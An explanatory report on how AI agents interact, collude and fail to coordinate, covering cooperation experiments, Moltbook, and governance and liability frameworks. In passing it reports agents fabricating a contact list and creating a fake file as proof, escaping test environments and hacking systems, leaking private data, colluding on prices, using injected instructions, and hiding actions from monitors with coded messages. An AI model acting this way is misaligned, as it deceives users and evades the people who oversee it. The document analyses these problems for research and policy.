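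Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* reports that online retailers with faster pricing tend to charge less than slower ones. This is consistent with the model, in which the fast retailer undercuts the slow one while both may charge more than they would without the software.

Agents therefore don't need to be very capable to harm customers. The petrol software was simple only by today's standards, since its sellers described it as machine learning. But it did not need the language or private messages that Anthropic's agents used to agree on minimum prices in the laboratory. The petrol study does not show whether more capable software would have raised margins further.

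### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, looks like an ideal place to observe how agents with different owners interact. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) puts its size at more than two million registered agents. Soon after the forum opened, press reports described agents founding a religion and publishing manifestos against humanity.

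People did much of this. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled some 1.5 million agents, and journalists who found that a security flaw let anyone post as any agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments Li collected. After the platform intervened, those accounts produced 0.5% of the platform's activity.

Li tried to separate agents acting alone from those that people were prompting. The software behind most Moltbook agents runs them on a schedule, for example every four hours, so an agent acting alone should post at fairly regular intervals. Li scored each agent by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. A score of 0 means perfectly even gaps. Li took a score below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a score above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with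 at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5 and 54.8% scored above 1. None of the six viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

The method probably undercounts autonomous agents. If an agent wakes on schedule but posts with probability q at each wake-up, its expected score is about √(1 − q). An agent that posts on half of its wake-ups would score 0.71, which Li treats as ambiguous, and only agents that post on more than three quarters of their wake-ups would score below 0.5. But random skipping can't push the score above 1 in the long run, so the 54.8% needs another explanation, such as human prompting or interruptions.

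Even an agent with a regular schedule is not fully independent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) reports that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. Owners interviewed for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) shaped their agents' material and limits but did not control individual posts. *When Agents Talk* also documents people running spam campaigns and hiding instructions in posts to take control of other agents. These attacks did harm through the network, but they were human manipulation rather than a failure of agents to coordinate.

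Researchers disagree about how much the agents interacted. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded to social rewards, adopted each community's norms and enforced them on others. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment, and that agents rarely returned one another's attention. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the platform only thinly imitates human exchange. Both accounts may be right, since an agent can copy a community's style without holding a conversation. But agents that seldom reply to one another have few chances to reach or dispute an agreement, so Moltbook offers little evidence about conflict.

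### Individual incidents

Outside these large collections, reports of agents interfering with one another are few and give little detail. Anthropic, for instance, does not describe the real case behind its experiment with three rival programmers. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) discusses two 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents organised among themselves, with some conflict and overwriting, but much of the record remains sealed.

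In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues spent two weeks probing live agents that had email and chat accounts, according to a press report carried by SoylentNews. The failures they found are hard to classify. Some agents kept exchanging messages for at least nine days, using up computing resources for no clear purpose. This was an interaction failure, because it required a partner that kept replying. Other agents disclosed private information from their mailboxes, which a single agent could do by itself. Some failures were partly manipulation, because they began with hostile instructions from the researchers. A company might log all three kinds as "multi-agent incidents", although they need different remedies. The researchers were trying to provoke failures, so the test can't show how common each kind is.

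### Whether failures change with capability

None of these records shows coordination failures becoming more or less common as agents improve. The GitHub studies come closest to having the necessary data, but they compare products rather than stronger and weaker models doing the same work.

Even if each record named the model, researchers would need to compare changes of similar size and difficulty in the same projects, before and after an upgrade. Suppose an older agent makes only two-line changes, and 10% of them conflict. If it made 25-line changes, 30% of those would conflict. For a newer agent, the rates are 8% and 25%. If half of the newer agent's changes are 25 lines long, its overall rate is 16.5%, so it would look worse in the log than the older agent despite being better at both kinds of change.

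The petrol data contain one hint of a trend, although it concerns the software's experience rather than a stronger model. In the 2021 draft, margins did not start to rise until about a year after both stations in a market had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues suggest that the programs needed that time to learn that undercutting was unprofitable. If so, customers began paying higher margins as the software got better at earning money for its owners. But the station owners may also have needed a year to trust the software or change its settings, and the price records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

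## Experiments with rules set in advance

Unlike records of running systems, experiments can show what would have happened under different rules, because researchers can put the same agents in the same situation with and without a rule. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the first side-by-side comparison of cooperation mechanisms for language models. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the older GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

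The models played four social dilemmas. The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the booking example, and the traveller's dilemma used prices from 2 to 5. In the public goods game, three players each chose whether to put 1 unit into a pot. The pot grew by half and was split equally among all three, so a contributor got back only half of its own unit. In the trust game, one player had already entrusted $1 to another and chose whether to add $4. The second player quadrupled the money and chose whether to split the proceeds. Each would earn $10 if the first added the $4 and the second split the proceeds, and $4 if the first kept the $4 and the second kept the proceeds.

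The researchers told every agent to maximise its own points, so the experiment tests whether rules can make cooperation pay for selfish agents.

### How the four mechanisms work

With repetition, the same agents play the same game over multiple rounds. They see the last three rounds, and after each round there is an 80% chance of another. That is well above the 50% needed for grim trigger to sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

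Under the reputation rule, agents change partners every round, and each sees what its new partner did in the last three rounds. An agent that defects may never meet its victim again, but later partners can refuse to cooperate with it. A fuller version also shows how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, which helps an agent tell an unprovoked defection from a punishment.

In mediation, each agent first designs a mediator, a public plan for playing on behalf of any agent that hands over its decision. The agents vote for every plan they approve of, and the plan with the most votes takes effect. Each agent then either delegates or plays for itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good plan is to cooperate if both agents delegate and to defect if only one does. Under this plan, an agent never does worse by delegating than by playing for itself. If the other agent delegates, delegating earns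 2 and playing for itself earns at most 1. If the other agent plays for itself, the mediator defects, which is the best reply anyway.

With contracts, players propose and vote in the same way, but the winning proposal sets payments between them that depend on what they do. It takes effect only if every player accepts it. Like the contract between the two booking agents, it can make cooperating the better choice whatever the others do.

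Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each mechanism. Everyone defecting remains an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict which mechanism will work best in practice.

### What the models did

In the table, 0 is the average payoff if everyone defects and 100 is the average payoff if everyone cooperates. The figures for individual games are the published payoffs converted to this scale.

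| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Average | Average after selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 36 | 89 | 33 | 59 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 41 | 4 | 67 | 17 | 32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36 | 2 | 43 | 10 | 23 | – |
| Mediation | 83 | 67 | 81 | 47 | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 84 | 71 | 78 | 88 | 80 | 100 |

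Without a mechanism, all the newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning, while GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. In the prisoner's dilemma, this score is the percentage of choices that are cooperative. If one of the six models cooperated half the time and the others never did, the score would be about 8, so GPT-4o accounts for most of the 10.

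Contracts did best on average, but their lead over mediation came almost entirely from the public goods game, where three players have to delegate instead of two. In the other games, contracts and mediation were within four points of each other, and repetition beat both in the trust game.

Repetition had much less effect when partners changed. The average fell from 59 to 32, and to 23 when agents had the fuller record, even though that record should have helped them judge one another. The models punished agents that had just defected by defecting against them 80% to 100% of the time. But they also cooperated less with agents that had just cooperated than with agents that had no record, so agents had little reason to earn a good reputation.

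An average across agents can also hide individual losses. Under contracts in the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.85 on average, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had kept their money. Qwen3-30B earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 that full cooperation gives each player. Claude's result varied widely between runs, but it illustrates how an agent can lose by signing a contract that helps the group.

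### Why selection raised cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if users switched to the models that earned the most. The population began with equal shares of the six models. In each of 1,000 steps, higher-earning models gained share. A one-point advantage made a model's share grow about 10% faster.

Without a mechanism, this process drove out the more cooperative models and lowered the average score from 7 to 2. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it raised the score to 99 or 100. (The researchers could not run the simulation for reputation, because its scores don't come from fixed pairings of models.)

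The mechanisms changed which models did well. GPT-4o was the most cooperative model without a mechanism, but under mediation it scored 24, while Claude and both versions of Gemini scored between 85 and 87. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate when a good mediator was available. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best choice, but then picked an action at random to "stay unpredictable".

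This result is some of the best evidence that more capable agents coordinate better under the right rules. An agent that understands a well-designed mediator gains by using it, so selecting agents for selfish success favours those that cooperate. The result fits Krier's version of the optimistic claim, in which agents rely on institutions as well as their own ability.

But the evidence is more informative about the weakest models than about the strongest. Gemini 3 Flash did about as well without reasoning as with it, so extra reasoning made little difference once a model understood the rules. The simulation also changed only the mix of six existing models, all from 2025 or earlier. An agent trained to maximise profit under a contract might instead learn to look for loopholes. Tewolde and colleagues leave that test to future work.

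### A written ban and an enforced one

*CoopEval* gave agents rules that helped them cooperate. Other experiments use rules to stop agents from doing something profitable. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) did this in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

The experiments use a market from a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues. Two firms make the same two goods, and the price of each good is 100 minus half the total quantity of that good. Suppose one firm can make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. If they compete, each firm makes about 47 units of the good that costs it 40 and 27 of the other, both goods sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only the good that costs it 40, it produces 60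 units, sells them at 70 and earns 1,800. Dividing the market like this is a form of collusion, and the firms can do it without communicating.

The researchers ran this market 90 times under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules. In the second, their instructions included a written ban on collusion. In the third, software checked the firms' output for signs of market division and penalised firms according to a governance graph. The graph was a public list of the standings a firm could have and the permitted moves between them. A firm could go from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, and could return to good standing by changing its behaviour. Fines took 35% of a round's profit at first, then 75%, then all of it.

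| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the collusion score in all six pairings of models, which would happen by chance about one time in 32. The written ban had mixed effects. The score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 between two copies of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 between two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

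Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference with a simple condition. If p is the chance of detection, S is the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding, a selfish firm has no reason to collude when

pS ≥ Δπ.

In the example above, colluding adds about 356 a round, and the first fine would be 35% of 1,800, or 630. The software would have to catch collusion at least 56% of the time for that fine to deter it. If the fine were the full 1,800, catching it 20% of the time would be enough. A written ban has no penalty, so S is zero.

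The software issued 427 fines in 90 runs, and 81 of the runs had at least one warning or penalty, so reading the rules was not enough to make the agents comply. Agents under enforcement also received a notice every round about their standing and how to recover it, while the written ban never changed. Some of the improvement may come from this regular feedback. Sending the notices without the fines would separate the two effects.

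It is also less clear that customers benefited. The collusion score measures how far each firm specialises and how much one firm dominates each good, which is close to what the software punished, so firms could lower their scores without lowering their prices. Specialising also doesn't always raise prices. Lin and colleagues' firms often settled on roughly 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. That makes 85 units of each good in total and results in a price of 57.5, below the competitive price of about 63. The drop in profit doesn't prove that customers benefited, because the fines account for part of it.

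### When instructions are enough

Instructions alone have failed in other experiments. Xie and colleagues' agents took over resources nearly as often when told to leave existing work alone. Assigning roles or a chief executive also made little difference to Anthropic's game-building swarms. Roles don't give agents a way to combine incompatible pieces of code. These agents had no financial reason to disobey, so a lack of penalties may not explain the result.

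More specific instructions can work. The explicit protocol in Yadav and colleagues' office experiment helped several models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports similar results for agents that bypass their organisation's procedures by doing each other favours. Agents stopped asking each other directly for changes once the researchers told them to send requests through an administrator. But when agents could see one another's messages, they also volunteered help, which a rule about requests does not cover. Rules limiting what the helper could do worked better than rules about how to ask.

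An agent that follows instructions only when it has no reason to break them still needs supervision. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies one form of this, in which agents report each other's violations and an offender can lose its place and all later rewards. This could work at machine speed without a central monitor. However, the agents are competitors, so one might gain by making a false report, and someone must be able to check the accusation.

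### Fishing limits and self-made laws

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early test of whether agents could govern themselves by talking. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit, so the agents can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely. If they take more, the stock shrinks, and below 5 tonnes it collapses.

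GPT-4o did best of the 15 models tested, sustaining the resource for a full year in 8 of 15 runs across the lake and two equivalent settings. Many smaller models exhausted it in the first month. When a selfish newcomer joined, GPT-4o's groups succeeded in 5 of 15 runs, though chance could explain a drop of that size. Stopping the agents from talking increased overuse by about 22%.

Reminding the models what would happen if everyone took too much made the resource last four months longer on average. Piatti and colleagues present this as a form of moral reasoning, in which people ask "What if everybody does that?" But the reminder also stated the sustainable limit, which many of these models struggled to work out. On their own, none of them chose a sustainable catch more than 30% of the time. Part of the problem for weak models was therefore arithmetic, which greater capability should solve.

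Later versions added elected leaders, penalties and reputations. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let the agents write the rules themselves. After fishing and discussing, they could propose laws as short computer programs. Software tested each law and previewed its immediate effects for the agents. If a majority approved, the law ran automatically every round.

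Each agent needed 7 tonnes a round to survive. When the lake could easily feed everyone, lawmaking raised the number of runs in which nobody starved from 21 to 30 out of 40. The gain was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for testing several outcomes.

Lawmaking did not help when food was scarce. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity fell to 56 tonnes, which allowed a sustainable catch of 28 tonnes. Five agents need 35, so the lake could feed only four. Only 1 of 40 groups with lawmaking finished without anyone starving, compared with none of the groups without it. The agents often proposed removing members but rarely voted to do so. Most of these bills were poorly designed because they tried to remove two or more agents at once.

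Letting the agents reason for longer raised the number of successful groups from 1 to 11. This supports the idea that capability helps under the right rules, but all 11 groups succeeded by shrinking their membership. A group counted as successful if nobody starved, even if it had expelled someone. Starting with a shared store of 100 tonnes also produced 11 successes, and ten of those groups kept all five agents. The shortfall was at most 7 tonnes a round, so careful groups could have used the store to feed everyone for all 12 rounds. Most groups still failed, because success required both limiting their fishing and passing a law to distribute the food.

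The way the software displayed a law strongly affected how agents voted. In a separate test, agents approved a law 8% of the time when it would remove an agent immediately and the preview named that agent. They approved it 55% of the time when the removal would come later, so the preview showed no effect. Two thirds of those voting on the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most knew about it. Whoever designs the ballot can therefore affect the result without changing what the law eventually does.

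### From the laboratory to the world

*CoopEval* let every affected agent propose a contract and vote on the proposals. The agents' designs were often good, and one good proposal was usually enough for the whole group. Depending on the game, at least one proposal won everyone's approval in 70% to 90% of cases, with two exceptions. In real markets, a platform or the largest firm often writes the terms, and it may offer a contract that everyone prefers to having none but that gives it most of the gain. Anthropic's Mythos 5 agent tried to tilt its programming contest in a similar way.

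Trusting the mediator was not a problem in *CoopEval* either, because the software always carried out the mediator's published plan. A real mediator might favour a client, leak what agents tell it or have a fault. Agents would need a way to confirm that the program acting for them is the one they approved. Contracts have a similar difficulty, since someone must observe what each agent did and collect the payment. This is easy when the only actions are "cooperate" and "defect", but much harder when the dispute is about whether software works.

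Real agents can also act outside the mechanism. A fee for booking every slot doesn't deter a haulier's agent that can open several accounts and book one slot from each. Rehm cites a formal result that rules that don't cover every situation can't achieve the best outcome for a group on their own. Some cooperative disposition would then still be useful, because an agent that cares about the purpose of a rule has less reason to exploit gaps in it.

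Better tools for cooperation also make collusion easier, as Tewolde and colleagues warn. In the earlier example, three shops each earn 20 by charging 12, though any one of them could earn almost 60 by undercutting the others. They could sign a contract under which a shop that undercuts pays the other two more than 40 in total. Undercutting would then earn less than 20, so the cartel would hold even if the shops never expected to meet again. The contract passes every test in *CoopEval* because all the players propose it, accept it and gain from it, and customers have no vote.

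The same software could therefore protect customers by fining firms that divide a market, or just as easily harm them by fining firms that compete. The outcome depends on who controls the software and whether outsiders can inspect and challenge its rules.

### The case for institutions among agents

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), an essay in *Science*, argues that institutions should be central to AI safety. Developers now shape a model's behaviour largely by rewarding answers that people prefer. The essay compares this to a parent correcting a child, and argues that it can't scale to billions of agents that deal with one another. Human societies do not rely on everyone being virtuous. A court can work with different judges and lawyers because each role has known duties and limits. The essay proposes similar roles for agents and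 calls this approach "institutional alignment".

Evans and colleagues also want AI systems to check one another. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might review the risk assessments used by another branch of government. People would remain part of these institutions, and no system would regulate itself.

The blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* is a friendly but sceptical reply. Groups can make their members more foolish or more intelligent, and nobody knows which effect will dominate among agents. Commercial pressure may also make AI less like people, which would weaken any argument based on human society. The post adds that researchers with a stake in a technology may promise too much, and all three of the essay's authors have positions at Google.

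The experiments support parts of both arguments. Enforced penalties changed how selfish agents behaved, as the essay would predict, without changing the models. But auditors that run on similar models can fail together, so a system of checks needs auditors that make different mistakes. Reputation, one of the oldest human institutions, worked poorly in *CoopEval*. An institution that works among people may not work among agents, so designers need to test it on the models that will use it.

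## What governance frameworks require, and how fast they are made

Researchers can apply a rule to every agent in an experiment because they run all of them. Governments have to deal with agents that belong to different firms, may not identify themselves and may meet by accident. Four efforts to do so are Reid and colleagues' study for Australia's industry department, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's digital regulator (IMDA), the work on agent standards at the American standards institute (NIST), and the European Union's AI Act.

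| | Binding? | Covers interactions between agents? | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Australian study** | No | Yes, they are its subject | Firms, platforms, standards bodies or governments, depending on the setting |
| **Singapore's framework** | No | In part | Firms that deploy agents |
| **NIST's standards work** | No | In part, through agent identity | Standards bodies, and developers that adopt the standards |
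| **EU AI Act** | Yes | Mainly single systems and models | Firms that supply or deploy AI |

The only binding text of the four is also the one that deals least directly with interactions.

### Three settings, three sets of controls

Reid and colleagues sort systems by how much governance any two agents share. For each category, they list what can go wrong, what might prevent or limit it, and who can act. They don't prescribe any of these controls, leaving each organisation to weigh the expense against the risk.

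When one organisation runs every agent, many failures are misunderstandings or errors that spread. In one of the study's examples, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on as a plain sentence, and a booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form instead, an empty departure airport field would prompt the booking agent to ask.

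A form would not have helped in AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents work together. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet, asked to look the list up, created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed and searched for it for four days, even though people kept telling them it didn't exist. The agents ran on models from different companies, but this did not stop the error from spreading. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it.

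An organisation in this position can fix such problems by itself. It can make sure that shutting down an agent also shuts down any helpers it started. It can test its human supervisors by slipping known errors into the requests they review and counting how many they catch.

Agents from several organisations may also interact under common rules, such as those of an online marketplace. They can interpret even a complete form differently. For example, a buyer's agent might order coffee by entering a quantity of 18 and the date 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads 18 crates on 3 July. The participants therefore need an agreement that defines the terms as well as shared software that checks the form.

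In another example, a buyer lowers its agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 partway through a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it signs a deal above the new limit. The buyer can't cancel the deal on its own, since the seller is now relying on it. Checking the limit again before signing would prevent this, and a cooling-off period would let the buyer cancel.

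Collusion needs a different approach because the firms that run the agents profit from it. Reid and colleagues argue that the common agreement must make monitoring compulsory, and that the marketplace should look for matching price moves and suspend the agents involved. Detection can still be slow even when the data is available. Germany has a public register of petrol prices, but researchers published their evidence on pricing software only years after stations had adopted it.

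The study proposes compulsory delays and automatic pauses for agents that all react to the same signal. When agents are using up a common resource, it recommends keeping the exact trigger for a pause secret so that they can't stay just below it. Secrecy also makes it harder for an honest participant to challenge the trigger.

In open environments, no authority oversees all the agents. Reid and colleagues advise an organisation to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile. It can limit its own agent to a few harmless actions, or join voluntary schemes through which agents prove who they are. The dangers include a Sybil attack, in which one operator poses as many. For example, an operator with four identities can use three of them to post glowing reviews of the fourth. An attacker could also tamper with a popular tool and reach agents at dozens of firms that have never dealt with one another.

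Reid and colleagues stress that an organisation enters a more demanding setting because of where it chooses to deploy its agents, not because the agents become more capable. But they also point out that the choice isn't entirely the organisation's own. A customer-service agent built to talk to people becomes part of a larger system as soon as a customer sends an agent instead, and the company may not notice.

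### Problems without an owner

Some of the problems the study calls open are scientific. Testing each agent separately misses failures that arise between them, but testing them together can require a very large number of tests. Five agents that can each be in any of ten states have 100,000 possible combinations, and two runs from the same starting point may end differently. Risk assessors are also reluctant to approve a general-purpose agent when nobody can list everything it might do.

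Other problems are organisational. Companies rarely publish failures they catch internally, so their competitors have to discover the same failures. Companies also have no permanent venue for testing their agents against each other's. In open environments, no single operator can stop a failure spreading across several platforms, and one that tried might lack legal protection for interrupting other people's business.

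These gaps are social dilemmas among organisations. Every firm would benefit from a shared identity system or a joint emergency brake, but each would rather let others pay for it. Reid and colleagues argue that such infrastructure is cheaper to build now than to add once many agents depend on something else. They identify places where governments might need to step in, but make no policy recommendations.

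### Singapore, the United States and Europe

IMDA's framework is closer to a manual for a single company. It covers which tasks to give an agent, which tools to allow it, when a person must approve an action, and how to tell whether that person is only rubber-stamping. It advises building limits into software instead of relying on written instructions. This is consistent with the result from the simulated market, where fines reduced collusion and a written ban did not.

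IMDA added a passage on multi-agent risks in May 2026, naming miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Its example of conflict is a support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints while a revenue-protection agent blocks them. It suggests modest controls for interactions, such as having agents exchange structured messages and limiting the memory they share. These controls suit the refund dispute, which the company can settle itself, but are less suited to collusion, because the firms that would have to act earn more when their agents collude.

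The drug maker MSD, one of the companies in the framework, avoids many interactions by confining agents that come with outside software to the software vendor's own platform by default. This limits the damage the agents can do but gives up much of the benefit of having agents work together across systems.

In the United States, NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. A Berkeley Technology Law Journal blog post by Srinivasan describes the initiative's early work on agent identity, including a paper on adapting existing identity standards to systems of several agents. NIST's standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. California already has a binding rule, AB 316, which stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own.

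The EU AI Act divides responsibility mainly between providers, which supply AI, and deployers, which use it. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

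These powers help with a dangerous model from a known company, but they help less when an agent picks another provider's tool while running. As Srinivasan explains, responsibility is then spread among the firms that provide the models, systems and tools, and none of them can see the whole chain.

### Three firms and one frozen delivery

Suppose a clinic uses firm X's agent A to arrange delivery of a medicine that must stay cold but not freeze. Agent A hires firm Y's agent B to organise transport, and B calls firm Z's agent C, which controls a refrigerated van. A sends the maximum temperature as 8, without a unit, meaning Celsius as its customers expect. B passes the number on unchanged, as documented in its manual. C reads it as Fahrenheit, as documented in its own manual, and cools the van to about −13°C. The medicine freezes and the clinic loses €60,000 worth of it, although each agent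 worked as its maker intended.

Srinivasan finds that three familiar legal routes are hard to apply to a chain like this one. Product liability law can treat a manufacturer as the assembler of other firms' components, but this assumes that somebody chose the components in advance. Firm X did not choose B or C. Its agent found B during the job, and B found C. The law can also hold a principal responsible for what its agent had authority to do, but while the clinic authorised A, no person authorised the use of C. Finally, a court can divide blame among several wrongdoers, but it needs evidence of what each contributed, and agents' exchanges often go unrecorded.

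AB 316 would stop all three firms from blaming the AI's autonomy. It would not determine how much each of them owes.

Contracts may fill part of the gap. IMDA advises firms to agree on obligations with their suppliers beforehand, and the clinic's contract with X might cover spoiled goods. But that contract does not bind Z, and a patient who goes without the medicine may have no contract with any of the three firms.

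Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a record of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, who built it, what it received and what it produced. In this case, the record would show the number 8 passing through both handoffs without a unit. A court could then see how the accident happened, but would still have to decide which firm should have added the unit. Reid and colleagues similarly argue that better records help when evidence is missing or hard to interpret, but that sometimes no single step was decisive and investigators can attribute the harm only to the agents together.

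Legislators would therefore also need a rule for dividing the loss. Under joint and several liability, the clinic could collect the whole €60,000 from any one of the liable firms, which would then have to recover the others' shares. Under proportional liability, a court that assigned 20% of the blame to X, 30% to Y and 50% to Z would order them to pay €12,000, €18,000 and €30,000. If Z were bankrupt, the clinic would lose €30,000.

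Srinivasan's other option is to presume that X is mainly responsible, because its agent started the chain, unless X can show otherwise. X would then have a strong reason to check whom its agent hires. It might also refuse to deal with small or new suppliers.

### What the records would cost

Storing the text of these exchanges would be cheap. If a firm's agents complete a million tasks a day, with four messages per task and 10 kilobytes per message, they produce 40 gigabytes a day, or about 15 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive. Images, files and the agents' reasoning would add to this.

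Confidentiality is a bigger difficulty. The clinic's records might include patients' details, and a purchasing agent's records might reveal the most it would pay. Reid and colleagues suggest that each firm sign a record of its own agents' actions, and that a common identity system let investigators combine these records after an accident. A signature shows only that the firm vouches for the record, not that the record is true. But if the sender and the receiver each record a handoff, a false entry by one will conflict with the other's.

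Recording can also change how agents behave if developers train them to earn good scores from a monitor. The agents may learn to hide what they are doing, even by using coded messages. The Australian study therefore recommends keeping monitors' scores out of training. This protects the evidence, but developers then can't use it directly to correct the agents.

### Identifiers and protocols

A record is of little use if nobody can trace the agent in it to a responsible person or firm. Naming the model isn't enough, because thousands of copies of it may be working for different people. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique identity that others can check cryptographically, and linking it to a supervising agent, a person or a department. An agent should also have no more authority than the person it acts for.

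This becomes difficult when one agent serves several people with different permissions, or starts other agents to help it. An agent may also get around its limits by asking an agent with more access to act for it, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. The remedy is to check the original authority at each sensitive step, so that the second agent doesn't treat the first agent's request as permission.

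Communication protocols are shared formats for messages. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol connects them to one another. Both give developers a natural place to attach identities, check permissions and keep records. The protocols can't ensure that two agents mean the same thing by "8" or "03-07-2026", so firms still have to agree on a vocabulary.

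Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but that open environments lack an issuer everyone trusts. Websites had a similar problem until Let's Encrypt, a free automated service, began issuing the certificates that secure their connections. Withdrawing an agent's credential is also hard, because there may be no central list for others to check. Current systems deal with this by making credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months.

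Agent identification is further along where an existing network can organise it. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets merchants and banks recognise when an agent has made a purchase. An agent running on somebody's home computer has no comparable organisation to issue it an identity.

Lasting identities would help AI agents cooperate repeatedly, but they would also help them sustain a price cartel, because cartel members need to know who broke the agreement. An identity system therefore makes agents accountable only if somebody also monitors what they agree to.

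### Months to make a rule

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the rules for those models until August 2026. California moved faster with AB 316, a much narrower law that was introduced in January 2025 and took effect the following January. Singapore published its framework on January 22, 2026 (CMS, *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*), and had revised it by May 20 after hearing from more than 60 companies.

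Whether these times are long depends on how fast AI is changing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and published its assessment in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimated overall that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times.

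The last column of the table shows how many months' worth of progress, at the earlier rate, would occur during a similar process that began now if the estimate held throughout.

| Process | Months taken | Equivalent months of earlier progress (range) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 | 78 (51–117) |
| AI Act, proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models | 63 | 126 (82–189) |
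| AB 316, introduction to effect | 11 | 22 (14–33) |
| Singapore's framework, first version to revision | 4 | 8 (5–12) |

Singapore's figure covers a revision, not the time spent on the first draft. The revision needed no legislation, and compliance is voluntary. A binding rule can take less than a year, as AB 316 did, at least when it settles one question instead of regulating a whole industry.

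METR's estimate has several weaknesses as a guide to how quickly lawmakers need to act. It covers only one company, and its index relies on tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. But METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, and the pace could rise further as AI takes over more of that work.

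Outsiders also could not see part of the speed-up. Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7-times acceleration, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump where the internal data show continuing acceleration. Legislators who judge progress by released products may therefore both start late and move slowly.

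Rules about interactions don't necessarily go out of date as fast as agents improve at tasks. In the experiments on conflict, a model's developer often mattered more than its capability, and a duty to record handoffs applies to strong and weak agents alike. The rules most likely to go out of date are those that depend on what agents can't yet do, such as a requirement that a person review every transaction.

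### The case for general duties

One reply is that lawmakers don't need to keep up with new models, because duties to take reasonable care, honour contracts and avoid fixing prices apply whatever tools a firm uses. AB 316 takes this technology-neutral approach, covering anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, whatever its design. Courts can decide what counts as reasonable care as practice changes, without a new statute for each model. Detailed rules may even do harm by fixing today's designs in law.

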